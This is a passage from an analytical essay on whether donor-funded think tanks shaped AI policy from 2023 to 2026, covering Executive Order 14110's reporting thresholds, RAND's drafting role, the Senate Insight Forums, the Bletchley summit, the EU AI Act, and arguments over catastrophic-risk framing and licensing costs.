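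No similar case became public among the think tanks that took company money in 2023. ITIF argued against new controls and received money from Google and Microsoft, which had an interest in avoiding some of those controls. But it had defended technology companies' freedom to innovate since long before ChatGPT, so the companies probably chose an organisation that already agreed with them. Outsiders don't know the size of each gift, so they can't check whether larger gifts went with friendlier papers. Google's $20 million fund gave money to both sides of the licensing debate, which is evidence that it wasn't paying for a particular conclusion, though an organisation that hopes for a second grant may still criticise Google less.

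University researchers have undisclosed connections too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence before governments made far-reaching AI policy. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and the AI developer Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had other affiliations but did not name them. Casper and colleagues, who support more regulation, compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's strategy of delay. The missing disclosures do not show that anyone changed the article to please a company. Still, critics of Horizon who think undisclosed interests matter should object to these as well.

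### What researchers have found

Two academic papers from 2024 looked at influence more systematically. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States, for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked which outcomes would count as capture and how companies tried to bring them about. The experts described these channels:

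- agenda-setting, in 15 of the 17 interviews
- advocacy, in 13
- capture of academic research, in 10
- management of information, in nine
- influence through status, and influence over the media, in seven each.

Agenda-setting, the most common answer, works mainly by deciding which problems officials discuss, much as a grant can decide which problems a think tank studies. The interviews record what 17 informed people believed, which is too little evidence to establish how often each channel worked. The experts were also talking about companies, and mainly feared that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Only the last of these fears resembles Politico's concern about philanthropic money.

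In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community that Politico was worried about. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities both recruit people and produce claims about AI, and that the recruitment and the claims reinforce each other. A student might find the subject on a forum, enter a prize competition, get career advice and take a job at a think tank, meeting similar assumptions at every stage. This is a good explanation of how a donor can support a body of opinion without telling anybody what to write. But economists and civil rights lawyers also train and hire people who share their assumptions, and the paper does not measure whether AI safety is unusual in this respect.

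Neither paper compares think tanks' income with their recommendations. The nearest study, from another field, is a 2023 analysis by Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute of articles in three leading newspapers about American weapons and the war in Ukraine. When the articles cited a think tank, it had defence industry funding 85 per cent of the time. This shows whose experts journalists quoted, but not whether money had changed the experts' views. A similar count for AI would be fairly easy to make, but showing that funding changed opinions would require comparing positions from before and after each grant.

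### The charges of 2025 and 2026

Critics of Horizon criticized it again over chip exports. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that one fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

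Horizon replied that host offices decided what its fellows did. The placements give this some support. Nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. Some fellows had published criticism of effective altruists' warnings about AI. Horizon's funding was less varied than its placements. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

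By September 2026, the accusations had shifted to Anthropic's growing value. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Wilcox (2026) argued in an opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, that the company had benefited from well-funded think tanks and media projects that shared its concerns. Groups would also share those concerns if they had held them first and attracted sympathetic donors later.

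The writer Kevin Bass made the most specific claim. He said Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund foundations that supported METR, which succeeded ARC Evals and tests Anthropic's models for danger. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that they brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

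Moskovitz's reply answers the suggestion that he was enriching himself well, but it does less to remove the foundation's conflict of interest. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. A foundation with a stake that large has more to give away when the company does well, and less if an evaluator it supports finds a reason to stop a release.

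## Did the think tanks change policy?

Several ideas that think tanks put forward in 2023 appeared in government documents within months. Officials had also heard from companies, academics, foreign governments and their own staff, so a resemblance alone does not show where an idea came from. A convincing case for influence needs evidence on four points:

- timing: the think tank made its proposal before officials had settled on theirs
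- access: the proposal reached the people who wrote the policy
- match: the final text follows the proposal, preferably in some detail that other people would have been unlikely to choose
- rival explanations: no other source accounts for the match equally well.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule that suits one group is not, by itself, proof of regulatory capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats this warning for AI. An agency may also cite a public comment without changing its rule in response. The paper describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

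### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with civil rights, workers, immigration and the government's own use of AI as well as safety. The part closest to the think tanks' proposals was Section 4. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make companies report on their most capable models. A company that was training such a model, or planned to, had to describe the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions, the rule covered:

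- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- computing clusters with very fast internal connections that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the main threshold.

Jason Matheny of RAND had proposed something similar to the House Science Committee four months earlier:

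| | Matheny, June 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs to report | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models |
| Clusters to report | More than 1,000 AI chips | 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Models to report by size | More than 100 billion parameters | No separate limit |
| Safety tests | Companies must test before deployment | Companies must report their results |
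| Cloud customers | Checks required through government contracts | Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers |

Matheny's proposal and the order both use the figure of 10²⁶ operations, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a round number just above every existing model could have chosen 10²⁶ independently. Anderljung and colleagues also used it in July. The order's limit on clusters was about a hundred times Matheny's. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of the time, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the order covered clusters of about 100,000 such chips.

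### RAND's part in the drafting

The evidence on access is much better. On 15 December 2023 Politico published a report by Brendan Bordelon on RAND's work for the White House. Senator Ted Cruz summarised it in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. According to his summary, RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4 of the order. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed it. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller contribution, saying RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order, which does not rule out a role for his staff.

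Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, was hostile to the order and to RAND. In his letter, he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. He also claims that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, but he cites the two documents without comparing them point by point. But his account of RAND's access to the drafters is consistent with RAND's own. Cruz and RAND disagree about how much RAND wrote, and the drafts that would settle the question are not public.

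Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a RAND meeting at which employees expressed concern about its work on AI. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about it three days after the report. Some employees feared that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a way to put effective altruists' ideas into policy. Bordelon was more concerned about Matheny and Alstott's links to a movement with close ties to leading AI companies than about their move from the White House to a think tank that still advised it, which he did not find unusual. RAND again denied that the money affected its recommendations. The employees' worries deserve weight because they knew the organisation, but people who had not worked on the drafts could not say which clauses RAND had changed.

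### Other possible sources of the order

In July 2023 seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. The order required reports on much the same subjects, so officials could have arrived at the rule by making those promises mandatory.

Some of the officials had themselves come from think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI and helped prepare the order. He told the newspaper he had followed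 all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner accepts that his ties to CSET do not mean that CSET or its donors dictated his views.

Buchanan's position makes RAND's influence harder to isolate. If the officials in charge already shared much of RAND's outlook, its drafts may have supplied wording for something they intended to do anyway. RAND probably shaped the details of the reporting rule, but there is much less reason to think the order would have lacked such a rule without RAND.

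RAND's staff did not get everything they had asked for. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott said in April 2023 that he had shared his licensing proposal, meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. The order required companies to report but not to get a licence, and a president would probably have needed Congress to create a general licensing system.

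The order gave much of the technical work on safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. In December 2023 the House Science Committee's leaders from both parties wrote to NIST with concerns about how it would choose outside organisations for AI safety research and about the quality of work in that field. Some members of Congress were already resisting a larger role for such organisations, although the letter does not show who wrote the order.

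The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53. If RAND did persuade the White House to use that number, it may prove to be RAND's most lasting contribution.

### Who attended the Insight Forums

Congress kept a better record of whom it consulted. The Senate AI Working Group published the names of everyone at the nine AI Insight Forums. Its list has 174 entries, nine more than the 165 guests Lazzaro reported. This is probably because nine organisations each had two people at the first forum, as Meta did with Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg.

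Think tanks account for 27 of the 174 entries, or about 16 per cent. Adding the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaign, brings the total to 30. SCSP had four entries, because Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari each attended twice. Brookings and ITIF had three each, counting ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. Six of the 27 entries were for the forum on elections, six for the forum on national security, and only one for the forum on high-impact uses such as housing, health care and criminal justice.

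Companies had a much larger presence. Miller counted 44 people from industry (41 per cent) among the first 108 guests, and 14 from academia. Nearly 40 came from civil society, in which she included think tanks, trade unions and civic groups.

These counts show whom the senators chose to hear in one series of meetings, so they are a poor measure of influence. Nobody on the list represented RAND, even though its staff had been sending drafts to the White House that autumn. Nobody represented GovAI, AI Now or the R Street Institute either.

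### What the senators took from the forums

The roadmap that Chuck Schumer and his three colleagues published in May 2024 contains few explicit limits on AI, as IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* notes, but one of its proposals clearly matches a think tank's request. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, a figure that came from the National Security Commission on AI and that Bajraktari had repeated at the second forum. The commission had recommended increasing spending to that level gradually, with $8 billion in the 2024 financial year and $16 billion in 2025. According to the Senate AI Working Group, everyone at the second forum agreed that the government should spend at least $32 billion a year.

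The timing, access and match all support a claim of influence, and the source of the recommendation is known. But that source was a government commission, and SCSP's contribution was to keep promoting its recommendation after it closed. Universities and technology companies also had their own reasons to support more research funding. The recommendation changed the roadmap, but Congress did not provide the $32 billion.

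Other matches are looser. Matheny had asked for research on controls built into AI chips, and the roadmap encouraged committees to look into whether such controls were feasible. ITIF's Hodan Omaar had proposed an institute to define artificial general intelligence, and the roadmap asked committees to define it better and estimate how likely it was. The roadmap also asked committees to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release. Legislators risk little by asking for an idea to be studied, and the senators made dozens of such requests on behalf of people who disagreed with one another.

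Some participants thought they had gained very little. Public Knowledge, whose president had spoken at the privacy forum, complained that the roadmap played down or left out important public-interest values. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found some praise from industry, including from IBM's chief executive.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

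Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a more demanding plan in September 2023, before the forums began. Most of its main ideas had appeared elsewhere first:

| What the framework proposed | Where a similar idea had already appeared |
|---|---|
| An independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models | Alstott's draft in April, Sam Altman's testimony in May, Anderljung and colleagues in July |
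| Licences for models with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition | The approval process that Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC proposed in August |
| No Section 230 protection for AI | The two senators' own bill, S. 1993 |
| Export controls on advanced models and chips | The chip controls of October 2022 |
| Notice to people dealing with an AI system | The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 |

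Alstott's draft came early enough to have influenced the licensing proposal, and he had been circulating it in Congress. But the names of the 40 or so staffers he mentioned are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the two senators' offices read it. They also do not know whether Blumenthal's Horizon fellow worked on the plan.

Blumenthal and Hawley could equally well have got the idea of licensing from Altman, the head of OpenAI. He recommended it at a televised hearing of the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as its senior Republican, so they did not need a confidential memo to learn about it. Their framework also went further than either Altman or Alstott by proposing licences for uses such as facial recognition, which suggests that they combined ideas from groups that disagreed about priorities.

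### What Congress passed

In late November 2023, Schumer expected AI legislation to take months rather than years, and elections were among his highest priorities. Senator Amy Klobuchar had two bills ready, one to require labels on political advertisements made with AI and one to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates. Congress passed neither before the 2024 election and still has not passed a general AI law.

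The Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, is the clearest exception. Cruz, who introduced the bill, credited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Her story explains the law better than anything a think tank published, even though the law came after the forums and the roadmap had mentioned victims of such images.

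The think tanks mostly failed on legislation, as did nearly everyone else who wanted a broad federal law. Organisations that opposed new rules got the outcome they preferred, but Congress often fails to pass bills even when no one campaigns against them, so its inaction is weak evidence that these organisations persuaded it.

### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May 2023, and announced the British summit on 7 June. Tony Blair and William Hague published their proposal for a national AI laboratory the following week, too late to have prompted the summit or the task force, which already existed. Blair and Hague might have encouraged the government to turn the task force into a permanent institute.

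Research organisations had access to the people preparing the summit. In September, the task force named ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety among its partners. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Even if that was true, it does not show which decisions would have been different without them.

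The summit's declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its vocabulary resembles that of a July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. But AI companies' employees had helped to write that paper, and in the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Companies and researchers used the same terms and often wrote together, so the declaration's wording cannot show which of them the government was following.

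The policy that came out of the summit suited the companies better than it suited many of the think tanks. Britain did not introduce the licences that some GovAI researchers had discussed or the legal duties on developers that the Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended. Sunak also had his own reasons, since he wanted Britain to attract AI companies and lead international discussions about safety.

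### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

AI Now, Mozilla and their co-authors published their brief in April 2023, but the EU's member states had already included general-purpose AI in their negotiating position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had been arguing for this since 2021, so it has a stronger claim to influence based on timing. ChatGPT was probably more persuasive than either organisation, because it showed politicians that a law organised around particular uses would leave a gap.

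Companies lobbied hard in the other direction. According to documents that TIME obtained, OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. The final Act is consistent with that argument, since it sets separate duties for general-purpose models and does not automatically classify them as high-risk.

The governments of France, Germany and Italy came closest to removing those duties. In November 2023 they proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, also opposed strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Few think tanks had comparable access to a national government.

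The three governments did not get their way, because the European Parliament insisted on binding rules. The December agreement imposed basic duties on all providers and further duties for models that posed systemic risk. The Future Society, a think tank that worked on the Act in Brussels, had proposed a similar tiered approach in September. The tiers could plausibly have come from its proposal, though negotiators seeking a compromise between strict rules and none might have thought of them independently.

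The European threshold is a poor match for the American proposals. Negotiators chose 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure used by Matheny and by Anderljung and colleagues. The Commission expected this to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the strictest duties would at first fall on American companies. That made the rules easier for France and Germany to accept.

Think tanks seem to have had more influence in Brussels than in the US Congress, because the EU was already working on a bill and they could offer arguments and wording to the people who had to finish it. They needed the Parliament to keep the duties in the AI Act. The companies did not get everything they wanted either, even though three of the EU's largest governments supported them.

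### Evidence in public comments

Researchers can study many organisations at once through their written comments to American agencies. Tran and colleagues collected 40 federal requests for comment about AI to which the agencies had later published a response. Of the 13,698 comments submitted, they removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with mass mailings and unusable files. They used a language model to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. When they checked the model's results against comments that people had marked up by hand, about four in five of the citations it found were correct.

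In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, so one of the same length from a civil society group would have had about nine. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and trade associations and other coalitions cited 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

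Tran and colleagues interpret these figures by distinguishing an "honest broker", who widens a policymaker's choice of options, from an "issue advocate", who argues for one of them. They place civil society groups nearer to the honest brokers because these groups cited many kinds of source. The data are not enough to show this, since a comment can cite laws, articles and news reports that all support the same recommendation.

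Many organisations also cited themselves. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade or coalition groups. Think tanks naturally cite their own reports, because producing them is their job, but an agency that sees the same organisation's work in several comments may overestimate how much independent support an idea has.

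"Civil society" in this study includes campaign groups and other non-profits as well as think tanks, while CSET, as part of Georgetown, would probably count as a university. The results also concern the supply of evidence, not its effect. Many of the requests never led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test influence against. Businesses may have cited less because they expected to make their case through lobbying, testimony or other means.

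Agencies and legislators may also prefer evidence from people who already agree with them. In 2025, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both sides of American politics. Their study was not specifically about AI, but it complicates any attempt to measure influence by counting citations, because a committee may cite a think tank's research to defend a decision it had already made.

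## Did the focus on catastrophic risk crowd out other harms or favour incumbents?

Critics of the think tanks that worried about catastrophe usually argued both that talk of extinction drew lawmakers' limited attention away from discrimination, fraud and surveillance, and that licensing would protect OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, licensing could entrench OpenAI even if Congress dealt with every present harm.

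### The argument from limited attention

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, two computer scientists made the clearest case that a focus on catastrophic risk could crowd out other harms. Deborah Raji feared that it would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has a short attention span for technology and might act on AI once and then move on. If it used that one chance on a distant danger, people harmed by existing systems would get nothing.

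RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, since a think tank can hire more of them, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which has limited time. The warnings reached some senators, including Mitt Romney, who said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Such fear might make senators less interested in issues like hiring software, or it might make them pay more attention to AI in general.

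*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments on whether such narratives draw public attention away from immediate harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential threats, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

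Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
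| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this. Only one result in the table, the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, supports the charge of distraction. It narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold, and the larger third study did not replicate it. In that third study, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

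The experiments make it unlikely that extinction stories will stop voters from caring about present harms, but they are much weaker evidence about Congress. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. Participants also read five headlines once, while a Senate aide may hear from the same advisers for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

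Campaigners against catastrophic risk also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. Drawing on a message test with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, which are among the subjects that extinction talk was said to displace. Several of them work in campaigning or communications, so they were looking for effective messages.

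### What the Senate and the White House covered

The AI Insight Forums give a more direct measure of lawmakers' attention. Miller lists the guests at each session:

| Forum | Main subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General opening session | 22 |
| 2 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | Work | 15 |
| 4 | High-impact uses, such as finance, housing and health | 16 |
| 5 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
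| 7 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | National security | 21 |

The eighth forum had 17 of the 165 guests, about 10 per cent. Forums three to seven, which were mostly about the subjects Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to discuss, had 84, just over half. Chuck Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking everyone to take no more than 30 seconds to give their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. But the guests also discussed deepfakes, and Okezue Bell, president of an organisation called Fidutam, warned that discrimination and disinformation might grow into existential dangers.

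Discussion of present harms did run short of time at the fourth forum, but not because of catastrophic risk, as extinction was not on the agenda. The 16 guests shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, wanted to say more about banking algorithms that treat communities of color unfairly, but did not get another turn. Representatives of financial companies had talked at length about the benefits of AI, and the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of airtime.

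Executive Order 14110 also covered far more than catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 tasks for federal bodies. Safety standards and testing, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accounted for 23, or 15 per cent. Another 21 were about hiring AI specialists into government. The civil rights section required the health department to publish a plan for automated benefits systems, to promote notice to claimants, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. These were the protections missing in the Dutch benefits scandal.

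Counting tasks overstates how much the order did about present harms, because its safety tasks were more likely to have fixed deadlines. According to Stanford HAI, 90 per cent of the tasks in the safety section had one, compared with 64 per cent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. Under earlier AI orders, agencies had verifiably completed tasks with deadlines much more often than tasks without them.

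The wording of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) also differed by type of risk. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing the most capable models. The Labor Department had up to a year to publish guidance on hiring software. That guidance would have helped the warehouse applicant from the earlier example only if the employer was a federal contractor. The order merely "encouraged" two housing and finance regulators to consider using their powers against biased lending models.

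The president's legal powers probably explain much of this difference. The Defense Production Act gave him authority to require the safety reports, but he had no similar power to write new hiring rules for private employers, who were already subject to civil rights law. Critics who say concern about catastrophic risk dominated the order have not shown that officials could have done more about discrimination and chose not to.

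The Bletchley summit is stronger evidence that catastrophic risk crowded out other harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse that threatened global safety, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control. Only the fourth dealt with harm to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with such harms. This was a reasonable division of work between countries, but Britain did not then pass its own AI law to cover them.

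Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023, months after the pause letter and the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million. Its previous large grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled.

Since 2025, rules on catastrophic risk and on present harms have faced the same opposition in Washington. President Trump's order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, including the work on civil rights and the safety reports. The best-known AI law that Congress has passed since then, the Take It Down Act, deals with a present harm.

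### Who would pay for a licence

The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* argued that the focus on catastrophic risk favoured incumbents, and said the tech giants wanted to hold back open-source competitors. Its columnist had visited Anthropic, where co-founder Jack Clark compared controlling harmful AI to the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 proposal to put atomic weapons under United Nations control. Raji made the same charge about licensing, which she said would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it.

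Her argument depends on costs that do not grow with the size of the company. Suppose that tests, security and paperwork cost any developer $5 million a year. The table compares a rule that covers every developer with one that covers only those training models above 10²⁶ operations:

| | Revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule covers only models above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
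| Start-up training small models | $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Challenger training its first frontier model | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The first rule might close the start-up but would hardly affect the leader. The second would not affect the start-up. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, relied on the second case in his reply to Politico. He wrote that rules for frontier models would create costs specifically for companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

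Levine was right about the start-up, but compliance takes 33 times as large a share of the challenger's revenue as of the leader's, and the challenger is much more likely than the start-up to take the leader's customers. The challenger would also have to wait for a licence. If approval took four months and the challenger spent $30 million a month on staff and computers, the delay would cost $120 million, 24 times its yearly compliance bill. The leader might have to wait for its next model too, but it could keep selling the ones it already had licences for.

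The threshold doesn't protect a start-up that builds on somebody else's open model. If a licence barred Meta from publishing its weights, the start-up would lose a free input even though it needed no licence itself. Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that licensing could concentrate the industry, so on this point they and the critics disagreed mainly about whether the gain in safety justified that risk.

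None of this shows that the leading companies wanted licences. Sam Altman had asked for them in 2023, but Clark had opposed them as a way of picking winners, even though Anthropic, which Amazon was about to back with up to $4 billion, would probably have been one of those winners. Attendees at the eighth Insight Forum said the room quickly dismissed the idea that alarm about AI was a bid for regulatory capture, but the dismissal carries less weight because OpenAI and Anthropic both had people there. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, made a more telling observation when he told Miller that the guests who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. If he was right, having money at stake discouraged most of those guests from talking about catastrophe.

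### What the companies lobbied for

If the leading companies had wanted rules to shut out competitors, one would expect them to have supported demanding laws once legislators wrote them, and to have opposed exemptions for small firms. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the first serious test of this. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, but not to obtain a licence.

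OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules instead. Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) reported that in July Anthropic wanted the legislature to drop a proposed state agency and to penalise companies only after a disaster, or when one was imminent. After amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it exempted all but the most expensive models. The exemption protected small firms, but Newsom argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

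Altman had changed his mind about licensing by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the administration to shield AI developers from state laws. Edwards (2025), in *In 10 years, all bets are off*, reported that Amodei, by contrast, opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules that June. But Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act the same month, saying that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had written it to exempt small companies.

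The White House revived the charge of capture in October 2025, after Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the essay argued too many people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In a long reply, Amodei promised support for AI start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

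California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier, is a poor example of what Sacks described, because its main duties do not apply to small developers. A weaker version of his charge is more plausible. Anthropic already published a safety framework much like the one SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply, while some of its large rivals may have had to change more. Anthropic could benefit from this and still believe that the law is right.

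The split between the companies then extended to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but must name its donors), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* lists its backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. The PAC's first announced target was Alex Bores, the other main sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Brockman says he gives in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections.

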